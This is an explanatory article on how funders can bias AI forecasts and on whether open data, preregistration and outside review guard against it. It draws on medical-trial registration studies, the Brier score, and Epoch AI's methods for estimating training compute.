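# Open data, preregistered forecasts and outside review as guards against funder bias in AI forecasting

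## How a funder can bias a forecast, and three guards against it

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Some forecasts extend a measured trend, such as the computing power used to train new models. Others pool many people's judgements, or use a written model of how AI progress might speed up further progress. Governments use forecasts to time their laws, investors and companies to plan spending, and foundations to choose what to support. These groups also pay for most of the forecasting. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, takes money from both foundations and AI companies.

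Funder bias is a systematic tilt in what researchers study, estimate or publish towards what the funder wants or believes, whether or not anyone intends it. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which 108 paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. Some were led to believe, falsely, that they worked for the prosecution, and others that they worked for the defence. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The effect may not be the same size for forecasters on general research grants, who have a less clear idea than trial experts of which answer the funder wants.

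### From commission to headline

Suppose a foundation that pays for work on AI risk asks a small research group to forecast the year in which an AI model will first score 90% on a test of planning laboratory experiments. (The foundation, the group and the numbers are invented.) The foundation's interests can influence the forecast at five points between the commission and the headline.

The foundation has already had one chance to bias the forecast, when it chose the question. It could have asked when AI will run a laboratory unaided, which is probably a good deal later. It asked about a written test instead, which yields a nearer date however well the researchers do their work. A funder can have this influence even if it never contacts the researchers again.

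The group then collects data. Independent testers, who allow one attempt per problem, put the best model at 30% at the end of 2024, 45% a year later and 60% at the end of 2026. The AI companies allow several attempts and count the best one, which puts the latest model at 70%. If a company gives the group money or early access, its figure may be the easiest to get.

The forecaster next chooses a model and its parameters. A straight line through the testers' scores rises 15 points a year and reaches 90% at the end of 2028. But scores often flatten near the top of a test, so a modeller might prefer an S-shaped curve, which is a straight line in the log-odds of the score, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. That curve reaches 90% in late 2029, or in early 2029 if it starts from the companies' 70% with the same slope. The modeller might also add a parameter for AI speeding up its own development. If the pace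 doubles from here, the testers' curve reaches 90% in mid-2028. If the remaining problems are harder and the pace halves, it reaches 90% in autumn 2032. Each of these choices can be reasonably defended, so bias is hard to spot. A researcher who keeps adjusting the model until the answer looks sensible will probably stop sooner at an answer that the funder also finds sensible.

Once a forecast is finished, whoever decides whether to publish it can hold back an unwelcome date indefinitely for "further work", and readers won't know the forecast exists. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of a WIRED report on an alleged case. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least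 two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Outsiders have no good way to settle the matter because they cannot inspect unpublished studies.

Bias can enter last through the wording of the summary. Suppose the group's model puts the middle of its range in late 2029, with a one-in-ten chance of a date before mid-2028 and a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2032. Both "AI could pass within 18 months" and "AI may not pass until after 2032" would be true of that output.

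The funder's identity is a poor guide to which way a forecast is biased. A foundation worried about AI and a company looking for investors may both welcome a forecast with an early date, and the same company might prefer a late date when it talks to a regulator.

### What each guard can reach

Open data are data, and where relevant code, that anyone may download, check and reuse. With the group's files, an outsider could find the 70% that came from repeated attempts, replace it with the testers' 60%, rerun the curve at a different pace and compare the headline with the result. Open data therefore help guard against bias in the data, the model and the wording, but not in the choice of question. They also don't help with a forecast the group never released, because its files aren't available.

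Preregistration means fixing a forecast, or a plan of analysis, in a dated public record before anyone knows the outcome. Registering only the forecast stops anyone from changing the predicted date afterwards or redescribing the test to make the date look right, but the group may already have tried twenty settings and registered the one the foundation liked. To guard against that, the group would have to register its plan (data sources, type of curve, range of parameters) before running anything. A public record can also discourage a group from withholding results, since people can ask what became of a registered plan. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* notes that researchers report more null results where registration is mandatory.

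Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes researchers who get around preregistration by finishing an experiment and then registering it as if they had yet to run it. Journals cannot detect this. Forecasters of public events have less room to cheat this way, because readers can compare the date of the forecast with the date of the event. But a forecaster who has already seen an unreleased model's score could still do it.

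Outside review is criticism by people who did not produce the work, and it is adversarial when the reviewer is trying to show that the work is wrong. It is the only one of the three guards that can challenge the choice of question. For example, a critic may object that a written test is a poor substitute for laboratory work, but the critic cannot make anyone fund the better forecast. Reviewers can also check the data, the model and the wording, as far as the group has published them. They can't review a forecast they don't know about, and someone has to be willing to spend the time.

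### Reproducible, accurate, disinterested

A forecast is reproducible if another person with the same data and code gets the same numbers. It is accurate if it matches what happens, and disinterested if the people who made it have nothing to gain from a particular answer. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one of these properties for evidence of another.

A recent dispute in social science separates the first two. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had all used the same data to ask whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. An earlier version, Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, counts 1,253 statistical models from these teams, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive, and reports that the results leaned towards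 each team's own view of immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran the published analysis and got the same numbers. They then found that a quirk in the coding of a variable had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against the pattern. With those points restored, the link to ideology was no longer statistically significant. The original result was perfectly reproducible, and wrong or at least unsupported. (The criticism leaves the enormous spread of the teams' results standing, which should worry anyone relying on a single modeller's choices.)

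A forecaster with a stake in a forecast can also be more accurate than one without. An AI company may be the best available forecaster of its own next release because it knows the schedule, even though it has an obvious stake in what people expect. A retired schoolteacher with no stake may forecast the release poorly.

Disinterest is also the hardest of the three to certify. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the money and staff that link AI companies and their investors to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI models. It argues that a reasonable outsider, not the evaluator, has to judge whether the evaluator is independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's written standard. The standard's employment question covers only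 evaluators who work for the AI company "simultaneously", which leaves out recent jobs and pending offers. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the AI company Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed this itself, which counts somewhat in its favour, and the two essays document ties, not incorrect results. But forecasters have a similar incentive, since they may hope for another grant just as evaluators may hope to be invited to the next assessment.

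### Putting a number on accuracy

For accuracy, at least, there is a standard measure. It needs questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Will an AI model score 90% on this test by the end of 2028?", and it needs resolution, meaning a decision, under stated rules, about what the outcome was. The Brier score is then the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over the questions:

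$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability given to "yes" on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben:

| Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
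| No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 100% | 0 |
| No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.1625** | | **0.25** |

Both gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on three of the four questions. Ben was certain every time and scored 0.25, the same score anyone would get by answering 50% to every question.

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". The paper's worked example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the scale used here, which runs to 1 instead of Brier's original 2, the forecasts score 0.095. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would score 0.21.

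Why does the score reward honesty? Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is $p$ but states $q$. The forecaster then expects an error of $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$, and of $q^2$ with probability $1-p$. The sum rearranges to

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term is uncertainty that remains whatever the forecaster reports. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for misstating a belief, and it is zero only when $q=p$. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 60% to please a sponsor raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a rule "strictly proper" when reporting the true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that scoring by the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome would reward extreme answers. With a belief of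 30%, reporting 30% would give an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 0% would give 0.30.

This reasoning assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that a winner-takes-all prize breaks this assumption, because a contestant in second place has the best chance of winning by exaggerating their probabilities. A sponsor's money can also break it, because an expected loss of 0.09 is small compared with the value of a renewed contract.

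Even an honest score is weak evidence of skill after only a handful of questions. If every question is a coin toss, a forecaster who says 50% each time is exactly right. Over ten questions, a forecaster who says 60% each time still gets the better score whenever at least six answers are "yes", which happens 38% of the time. For an error of this size, MacKay estimates that the worse forecaster's chance of scoring better is about 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400. MacKay won a 2010 football forecasting tournament at the University of York, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, the margin had to be about 0.02 before anyone could be confident that it reflected skill.

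Skill is harder to tell from luck when there are more contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found that in simulations of large tournaments, the top score goes to one of the few most skilled contestants less often than people would expect. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that 100 questions were enough to detect a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time under a standard significance test. That simulation used independent questions, whereas the answers to questions about AI mostly depend on one another. One year of fast progress can make "yes" more likely on twenty benchmark questions at once, and a forecaster who was simply bullish will then look highly skilled on all of them.

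### Hits without the misses

A dated record proves that a forecast came before the event, but doesn't show how many other forecasts the same person made. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, can expect two hits on average and has an 88% chance ($1-0.9^{20}$) of at least one. If they later cite only the hits, with their genuine dates, they appear to have foresight. Yamada describes an equivalent in experimental science called "overissuing", in which a laboratory registers many nearly identical studies and reports only the successes. This is easiest for well-funded laboratories. It is even cheaper in forecasting, because a group need only register several dates under slightly different definitions.

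In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang argue that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. A forecaster who habitually strays far from the consensus will be right when something extreme happens but wrong the rest of the time. Denrell and Fang found support for their argument in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction.

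Telling readers about the selection may not help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and asked them to bet on a new firm. The examples swayed the bets even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

Publishing the complete list of forecasts does help, provided someone other than the forecaster resolves them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 and later counted 102 of 108 correct, or 127 of 147 on another tally. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 172 predictions from one of his books, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Some of the disagreement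 must come from the predictions themselves, which Kurzweil wrote in loose prose without rules for deciding what would count as true.

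## Registration and data sharing in medical trials

Kurzweil could score his own predictions generously because he had set no rules beforehand for what would count as a hit. The organisers of a drug trial can do much the same if they choose the trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures fourteen unrelated outcomes, such as strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital. By the usual standard of statistical significance, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.975^{14}$, or about 30%.

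Medicine guards against funder bias with trial registers, which are public databases where researchers record a trial's primary outcome (the measure that decides whether the treatment worked) and any secondary outcomes. Sponsors often sell the treatment being tested. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covering 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials, agreed with earlier reviews that company funding is associated with results that favour the company.

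### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed the large trials (direct costs above $500,000 a year) of heart drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 published in 2000 or later had. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones.

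Registration could have caused the drop by stopping researchers from choosing their primary measure after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to make that measure the primary one, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded on their original primary measure. That would be 48% to 56%, close to the old rate. This doesn't prove that the earlier researchers switched measures, though seven of the 30 earlier papers never specified a primary one.

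Kaplan and Irvin consider several rival explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift to comparisons with existing treatments, which are harder to beat, is unlikely to explain the results. Company money is an unlikely cause, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some company support, which should have made the results more positive. They also doubt that good drugs had become scarcer, because regulators had already approved the treatments tested. This argument is less convincing, because an approved drug can still fail when tested for a new use. Kaplan and Irvin concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves new treatments less to add, and that the institute had become much more involved in running its trials.

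The study also counts a trial as registered if it was entered in a register at any time before publication. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials in the paper's list first received funding before 2000, two of them as early as 1991. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, was created under a law passed in 1997, so some of these teams can't have registered there until their trials were well under way. Late registration may still have limited what the researchers could change, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before a trial starts.

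The later success rate also looks lower than registration alone would explain. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that, 57% is suspiciously high, but 8% is also somewhat low. Perhaps a public institute picks questions whose answers are in doubt. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish a cause, and the fall from 57% to 8% is best read as an upper limit on the effect of registration.

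### The same drug under different sponsors

A public institute has no drug to sell, so its trials test a guard against funder bias only indirectly. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, examined funder bias more directly by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. With other funding, it came out ahead in one trial out of three. Across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement.

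Most of that gap seems to come from unpublished trials. Sponsors' trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and the link was much weaker for other trials. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and nine-tenths of the gap, depending on how many there are. The visible features of trial design, such as dosage and the severity of patients' illness, accounted for about 4% of the gap, although the margin of error is wide.

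In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered. The sponsor effect was significantly smaller after that. It was also smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones, though this difference is significant only at a looser threshold. Oostrom does not credit registration with the whole improvement, because a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results and researchers' attitudes to secrecy were shifting anyway.

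Registration did not make every result public. Oostrom counted 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but had results for only 23% of them, even though the compilers of the underlying collection had searched registers and regulators' files and asked companies for data. Oostrom also cites estimates that fewer than half of trials complied with the 2007 law, and reports that the authorities had never fined anyone for breaking it.

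Outsiders can trace some of the missing trials because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own records. The University of Oxford describes a study that compared those records with what journals published about 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. According to the FDA, 15 of the trials had negative results. Journals reported seven of these as negative, and the other eight were either unpublished or presented as positive. Reporting was still much better than for older antidepressants, for which only 11% of negative trials were reported honestly.

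### Checking papers against the register

When a trial is published, someone still has to compare the paper with the register. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, with the register. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that let researchers change outcomes if they say so in the paper.

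Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke that rule. Authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote a letter of correction to the journal for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
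|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter. *The BMJ* published both of its letters only as online comments but issued a formal correction to one trial.

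Some of the editors' reasons were poor. NEJM replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. NEJM and JAMA both said they lacked space, yet NEJM's papers reported an average of about three undeclared new outcomes each, and JAMA's about four. In defending one trial, NEJM's editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

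The editors of *Annals* made a better case, arguing that register entries are often vague or out of date, that a plan can turn out to be wrong, and that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows for this, since a paper need only declare the change. Their stronger point was that the discrepancies they had looked into did not alter what the trials had found. COMPare deliberately did not judge this, so many of the undeclared departures behind its 87% figure may have been harmless. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review which found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials where this could be assessed.

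COMPare put its own coding sheets online for anyone to contest. Readers found two mistakes among 756 recorded discrepancies.

### Registration without a plan

Almost any result will match a registered outcome as vague as "health". In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied how much the detail of a registration matters in economics, where researchers can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. Their sample was 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 83 reported trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of the 83 also had an analysis plan attached to the registration.

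Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from the articles and counted how many fell just above and just below the threshold for statistical significance. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it passes, or journals reject analyses that don't, there will be more results just above the threshold than just below it. Registration on its own made no detectable difference to this pattern. But among registered trials, the share of barely significant results was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a plan than in those without one.

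A second method estimates how much more likely a statistically significant result is to be published than a nonsignificant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that both are equally likely to be published.

| Group of articles | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered, all | 1.65 |
| Registered, no analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Registered, with analysis plan | 1.38 |

These numbers support only tentative conclusions. Only 44 articles had a plan, and the difference in barely significant results disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues used the looser 10% threshold instead of the usual 5%. The difference was also not statistically significant when they compared trials that had a plan with unregistered trials. Registered trials without a plan look worse than unregistered ones in the table. Registration is unlikely to make researchers less honest, so it's more likely that different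 kinds of researcher choose different kinds of registration. Brodeur and colleagues treat the finding about plans as exploratory, and warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

They also read the registrations, and these findings depend less on statistics. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and eight articles contained no registered result of interest. Even so, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, found that economists give registered tests extra credibility, though they disagree about how much detail a registration needs.

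### When outsiders get the data

Outsiders need the data from a trial to see what happened to individual patients, which even a detailed plan can't show. The best-known case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, sponsored the trial, and the 2001 paper presented the drug as safe and effective.

*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how a later team obtained the original case report forms, the records kept on each patient, for 34% of the 275 participants. The team judged that the original researchers had mislabelled some harms, for example by recording "suicidality" as the less serious "mood lability". It concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety. A register could not have revealed the mislabelling, because it happened inside the trial, when people classified the events.

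The researchers who reanalysed the trial spent years getting the data, months analysing them and another year producing a version that the BMJ would publish. The original journal attached an expression of concern to the 2001 paper on September 30, 2025, according to Gizmodo, a decade after the reanalysis and only after a critic had sued. A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit. New York's attorney general had sued GSK much earlier, in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

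How often a reanalysis overturns a trial depends heavily on whose data outsiders can get. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports an attempt to repeat the analyses of 62 trials behind medicines that the European regulator had assessed. The researchers got data for ten. The conclusions of all ten held up, and none had switched its primary outcome. This is reassuring about those ten trials, but the sponsors of the other 52 may have had administrative reasons for not sharing, or they may have had something to hide, and the study doesn't show which.

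Results were much worse where researchers had used a shared database instead of running a trial. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* reran 11 studies of joint replacement and found that the conclusions of seven changed. Like most people who model AI progress, database researchers have more room than trial researchers to make mistakes or steer the results, because they decide for themselves which patients to include and which differences between patients to adjust for.

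Data described as "available on request" may not be available. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis*, a 2026 critique of a study of heat strain in farm workers, describes asking for data that the published article had promised on reasonable request. The study's authors did not share the data. They instead reran part of the analysis using a method meant to account for similarities among workers in the same crew, and two of the three significant effects in one model were no longer significant. Without the data, the critics could not check the new analysis.

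Companies have accepted registration much more readily than data sharing. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The full protocol was available for 359 of them and the statistical plan for 336, but only 5 had data classed as available to others. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 364 trials (89%), and the rate was similar with a public protocol (90%) and without one (84%). Successful trials probably attract more citations, which would explain part of the high rate. But a company can also write a sound protocol for a trial it already expects to win. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test the more effective drugs and to choose weaker ones for comparison, and registration leaves that choice to the sponsor.

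Reanalysts also make choices that can affect the result. When Wilshire and colleagues reanalysed PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, they used the scoring in an early version of the analysis plan and reported that the benefits disappeared. The trial's investigators replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that a later, approved plan had replaced that scoring. They added that the critics had no clear plan of their own, left out one of the four treatment groups, and eliminated the remaining statistical significance only by correcting excessively for multiple tests. The investigators were defending their own work, but a hostile reviewer can try many analysis settings to get a preferred result, just as a sponsor can. A reanalysis therefore deserves more weight if its plan was public before the reviewer opened the data.

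### From trials to forecasts

AI forecasters could adopt some of these practices now. A group that records only a predicted date is like an economist who registers a trial without an analysis plan, and the limited evidence from economics favours registering the plan as well. CONSORT's rule about changes would also work well for forecasts. AI forecasters often have good reason to revise a model when new systems appear, and they can do so honestly by keeping the old plan public and listing what they changed.

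Checking will cost somebody time. One to seven hours was enough for a trial because the protocol and the paper had a standard form, and a forecasting model with its own code and assumptions will usually take longer. On the other hand, a critic of a forecast can post the criticism online the same day, without needing the consent of an editor who published the original. The drawback is that nobody is in charge of the record, so a forecaster can ignore the critic indefinitely. (Study 329 is a reminder that a journal can do that too, for twenty years.)

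Researchers learned about unpublished antidepressant trials from FDA files because companies had to send the agency their results, whether or not they were favorable. Forecasting has no equivalent record, and no law requires forecasting groups to disclose models they ran and shelved. This gap is serious if Oostrom is right that unpublished trials were the main source of the sponsor effect in psychiatric drugs. A voluntary register would cover only the groups that chose to use it.

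Trials also usually end within a few years, and different sponsors test the same drugs repeatedly. That repetition let Oostrom measure the effect of funding. An AI forecast can be checked against only one outcome, which for some questions is decades away. If groups with different funders forecast the same event, a reader could see a gap between their dates immediately but would have to wait for the event to learn which group was wrong.

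## Epoch AI's open database of AI models

Epoch AI's main database covers more than 3,500 AI models since 1950. Anyone may download it for free as a table and reuse it under a Creative Commons licence, provided they credit the source.

The most important column for forecasting is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Forecasters can extrapolate this trend, and any bias in the compute data then carries over into their forecasts.

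### What the table contains

Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's columns, counts 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. Other columns give the developer, the release date and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Many rows also have notes showing how Epoch reached its numbers.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires that a model learns from data, has actually been trained, and is shown to exist by reliable documents. Epoch marks a model as notable if, for example, it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users or the best result on a recognised benchmark. Staff may also add models to this group at their discretion. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute, so trends in these entries are a poor guide to typical AI projects. Coverage is best for language and vision models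 since 2018 and thin before 2010.

Epoch's definitions are inconsistent. The database's main page still gives the citation threshold as 1,000, and it defines "frontier" models as the top ten by training compute at release, while *Records* uses the top five. A sceptic who notices the discrepancy can apply either rule to the downloaded table and see whether the trend changes.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) mentions a process for auditing accuracy, which the *Epoch Database Guide* from early 2024 describes most fully. Reviewers compared each new entry with similar models and looked harder at entries that claimed more certainty, but Epoch did not expect them to redo all the work. Staff made periodic spot checks. If they found a mistake they couldn't fix, they labelled the entry "Wrong" and kept it out of the table of notable models. Outsiders could propose entries, and Epoch paid a bounty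 for missing models.

Epoch AI also publishes a *Changelog*, but its only three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, concern the documentation or the layout. To check whether Epoch has raised or lowered its figure for a particular model, a reader would need to have saved an old copy of the table. A list of revised estimates, in the spirit of CONSORT, would solve this.

### Counting compute when the developer publishes the details

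Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains two ways to work out training compute. The preferred one counts operations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training it must also work backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens needs about

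$$C\approx 6ND$$

If the developer runs through the same data several times, each pass counts.

Meta released Llama 2-70B in 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about $6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(2\times10^{12})=8.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second. Chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data, and typically reach 30% to 50% of their maximum speed. Epoch assumed 40%:

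$$1{,}720{,}320\times 3{,}600\times(311.84\times10^{12})\times 0.40\approx 7.7\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The two results differ by less than a tenth. This agreement is reassuring because they were calculated from different facts, though all the facts come from Meta.

The open table also lets readers spot a circular check. Epoch lists the chips' utilisation for this model as 41.91975%, which is exactly $8.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a figure between the two estimates, divided by the chips' maximum output over those hours. Epoch apparently derived the utilisation from the compute rather than measuring it, so readers can't use it to confirm the compute.

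Each entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. One missing detail can move a model down a level. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, reported using one chip for a week but not the numerical format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

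### Estimating compute for secret models

OpenAI did not publish the details of GPT-4, so Epoch estimated its training compute at $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP from second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from $7\times10^{23}$, less than was used to train Llama 2-70B, to $6.5\times10^{26}$. Few people would believe the lower end. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, describes the same estimate as "low-precision" and uses "speculative" only for even vaguer ones.

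When there is no usable report about a model's hardware, Epoch estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. This method gave an estimate of $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

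To test the method, Epoch hid the compute of models for which it was known and tried to recover it:

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | $1.0\times10^{24}$ | $4.6\times10^{24}$ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | $3.0\times10^{24}$ | $3.4\times10^{24}$ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | $7.9\times10^{24}$ | $1.5\times10^{25}$ | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | $3.8\times10^{25}$ | $2.6\times10^{25}$ | 0.7 |

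Across all tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The error may be larger for secret models, because the tests included only models whose developers had disclosed enough about them. If a secretive company has found more efficient ways to train, its models will score well for the compute they used, and the method will overestimate that compute. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting the curves only to fairly efficient models.

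Epoch also doesn't use the method where it would probably fail. OpenAI's o1 and o3 do a lot of extra computing when they answer a question, which raises their scores without additional training. Epoch believes both exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP but gives no figure. For Llama 3.1-405B, in the same list, Epoch estimates $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP from the model's published parameters and data.

### Chip sales and data centres

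Epoch has since built open databases of chip sales and the data centres that house the chips. These are better tests of Epoch's accuracy, because companies sometimes disclose the true numbers later.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes a model that estimates how many chips Nvidia sold by dividing the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Epoch suggests several reasons for the Blackwell gap, such as prices set too high, but chose not to resolve it fully. The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks because Epoch had lowered its chip estimate by raising its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025,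 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. The code is public, so readers who doubt the prices can substitute their own.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres relies on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so analysts count the cooling units on a site, estimate how much heat each can remove, and work back to the power the computers draw. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implied about 212 MW.

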